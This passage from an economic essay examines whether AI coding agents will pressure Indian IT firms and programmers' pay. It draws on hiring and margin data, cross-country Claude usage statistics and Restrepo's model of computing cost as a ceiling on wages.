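Profits have held up so far. In July to September 2026, TCS had an operating margin of 24% and Infosys 21%. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributes the industry's stable margins partly to productivity gains from AI. Revenue growth was slow at four of the largest firms, between zero and 2.3% for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). The brokerage Systematix expects AI to put more pressure on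 the price of traditional services in the near to medium term, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services before new demand* (2026).

The largest suppliers are hiring again. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports that the top five added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier. The increase looks large mainly because TCS was laying people off in 2025 (more than 12,000 according to Ishwarbharath and colleagues, nearly 20,000 according to Das). The five companies employ more than a million people, so they grew by less than 2% in six months.

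Graduates made up 60% to 65% of net hiring. Infosys plans to recruit 20,000 this financial year and TCS 25,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view of V. Balakrishnan, a former Infosys finance chief, that coding agents have ended the industry's need for large numbers of beginners. They fit the pay calculation better, since graduates are the last programmers an agent would undercut. But companies under pressure to lower prices might hire more beginners regardless of what agents cost.

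None of these figures measures how much work agents do. Infosys describes 84% of its workforce as "enabled on AI", which could mean anything from a training course to daily use. The large suppliers seem to be adopting AI despite low local pay, and their clients give them a reason to. Firms that write software for Indian customers at Indian prices have much less reason to adopt it. Cheap labour is most likely to delay agents at these firms, but evidence on them is scarce.

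### How use of AI varies with national income

Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of conversations on Claude's website and apps in August 2025 by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. The US scored 3.62, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was about 13 times as high in the US as in India.

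Across countries, Claude use per person was 0.7% higher where GDP per working-age person was 1% higher. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much per person.

Low wages could explain part of this pattern, but several signs in the data suggest that other causes matter more. The sample includes free accounts, and price cannot keep people from using those. It also counts everyone of working age, and poorer countries have fewer people in office jobs that Claude can help with. Appel and colleagues point to internet access, regulation, awareness of the technology and trust in it as well. Language may matter too, though probably not for programmers at Indian exporters, who already work with English-speaking clients.

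India accounted for 7.2% of all conversations, second only to the US. More than half of its use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, so India had about a tenth or more of the world's coding conversations. This suggests that low programmer wages are not the main reason for India's low use, since they should reduce coding use the most.

The way people used Claude also goes against the wage explanation. Users in countries with low use were more likely to hand over a complete task instead of working through it with Claude, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of task. Employers with cheap labour have less reason to do that. Appel and colleagues suggest that culture may be a factor, or that early adopters everywhere tend to delegate more.

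Differences within the US suggest that the kind of work people do affects how much they use AI. Use was 1.8% higher for each 1% increase in a state's GDP per person. That is a steeper increase than between countries, even though internet access and language vary much less between states. GDP per person explained less than half the variation in use between states. Washington, DC, had the highest use, with an unusually large amount of document editing and help with job applications.

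These figures are more than a year old and exclude businesses that pay by the token, so they don't cover agents used at companies like TCS. A better test would compare an international company's Indian and American programmers, who have the same tools but are paid very differently. If wages matter, the American teams should use agents more for the same kinds of task.

### Computing cost as a ceiling on pay

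If an agent does the same work to the same standard, programmers cannot charge much more than the agent costs for long, because clients would switch. If the agent completed every three-hour task correctly for $11 and needed no review, the most a programmer could charge for that work would be about $3.70 an hour, less than TCS's median pay and about a thirtieth of the cost of an American engineer. With the failures and review in the earlier example, the maximum is $12.50 an hour, the same as the break-even wage.

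Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In his model, people and computers can both do any task:

work done = L + Q/α

If matching one unit of human labour on a task takes α units of computing, and each unit of computing is worth A, nobody will pay a person more than A × α per unit of labour on that task. For example, if computing costs $2 a unit and an hour of someone's work takes five units to match, the ceiling is $10 an hour. Most people can do more than one task, so in the long run their ceiling depends on the one with the highest α. For a programmer, that might be working out what a client needs rather than writing code.

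The model rests on strong assumptions:

- Computers can eventually do every task with a finite amount of computing and no human help.
- The supply of computing grows without limit.
- Competition ensures that workers and computing each earn what they add to output.
- Doubling every input doubles output.

Under these assumptions, the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing while pay stays below the ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Pay itself does not, because computing always has other valuable uses and a person who does a task frees some of it. Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before the technology arrived. Otherwise, a group of workers could produce more by going back to the old methods. That result covers all workers together and offers no protection to programmers in particular, or to India. (Restrepo has been a member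 of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

How quickly pay adjusts depends on what limits automation. Pay changes smoothly if computing is scarce, because employers automate gradually as it becomes cheaper, but it can drop suddenly if computing is plentiful and AI becomes able to do work it previously could not. Restrepo's model has only one economy, but it suggests a difference between the United States and India. An agent's attempt costs about 3% as much as an American engineer, so the engineer's pay depends mainly on what agents still cannot do reliably. For an Indian programmer on local pay, the price of computing is also an obstacle to automation, which should make any adjustment more gradual. But the suppliers' prices are well above the $12.50 ceiling and could come under pressure long before their programmers' wages do.

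### What weakens the ceiling

Scarce computing raises the ceiling. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which would make all those computers equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. An attempt by a coding agent costs $11, so coding agents evidently need far less computing than that comparison implies. But other kinds of work may need much more, and a surge in demand can raise the price of computing for everyone.

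In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing will keep growing as he assumes. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. For language models, better algorithms had the same effect from 2014 to 2023 as using 22,000 times as much computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. The ceiling could therefore keep falling even if chips stopped improving, until algorithms reached their own limits.

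The need for human review weakens the ceiling more directly, because AI systems in the model need no human guidance. In the three-hour example, people still work 71% of the original hours. Token prices don't limit what a reviewer can charge until software can also do the review.

Some buyers also prefer human workers. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators pay to watch human effort. Restrepo responds to this kind of objection by arguing that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, in which case the preference only makes α larger. His argument is more convincing for a medical diagnosis than for a football match.

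Many clients want a company to be responsible if their code fails, though few care who wrote it. Under its contract with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech is reportedly paid nothing in the first year and then paid according to efficiency gains and business results. E.ON is partly paying for HCLTech's willingness to take that risk, which a cheaper AI agent does not provide.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain from the change. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas workers today start from partial automation. They also cite research finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

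Pay in India shows at most an early sign of a ceiling. Koli (2026) reports in *AI Job Salaries Jump 23% Since 2024 As Legacy Tech Pay Declines* that pay for AI jobs has risen 23% since 2024, while pay in some traditional IT roles has fallen. The model predicts this pattern if programmers earn more by moving to work that is harder for AI to do. But weak demand for traditional services could also have lowered pay, and median pay at Infosys still rose by about 4% in the year to March 2026.
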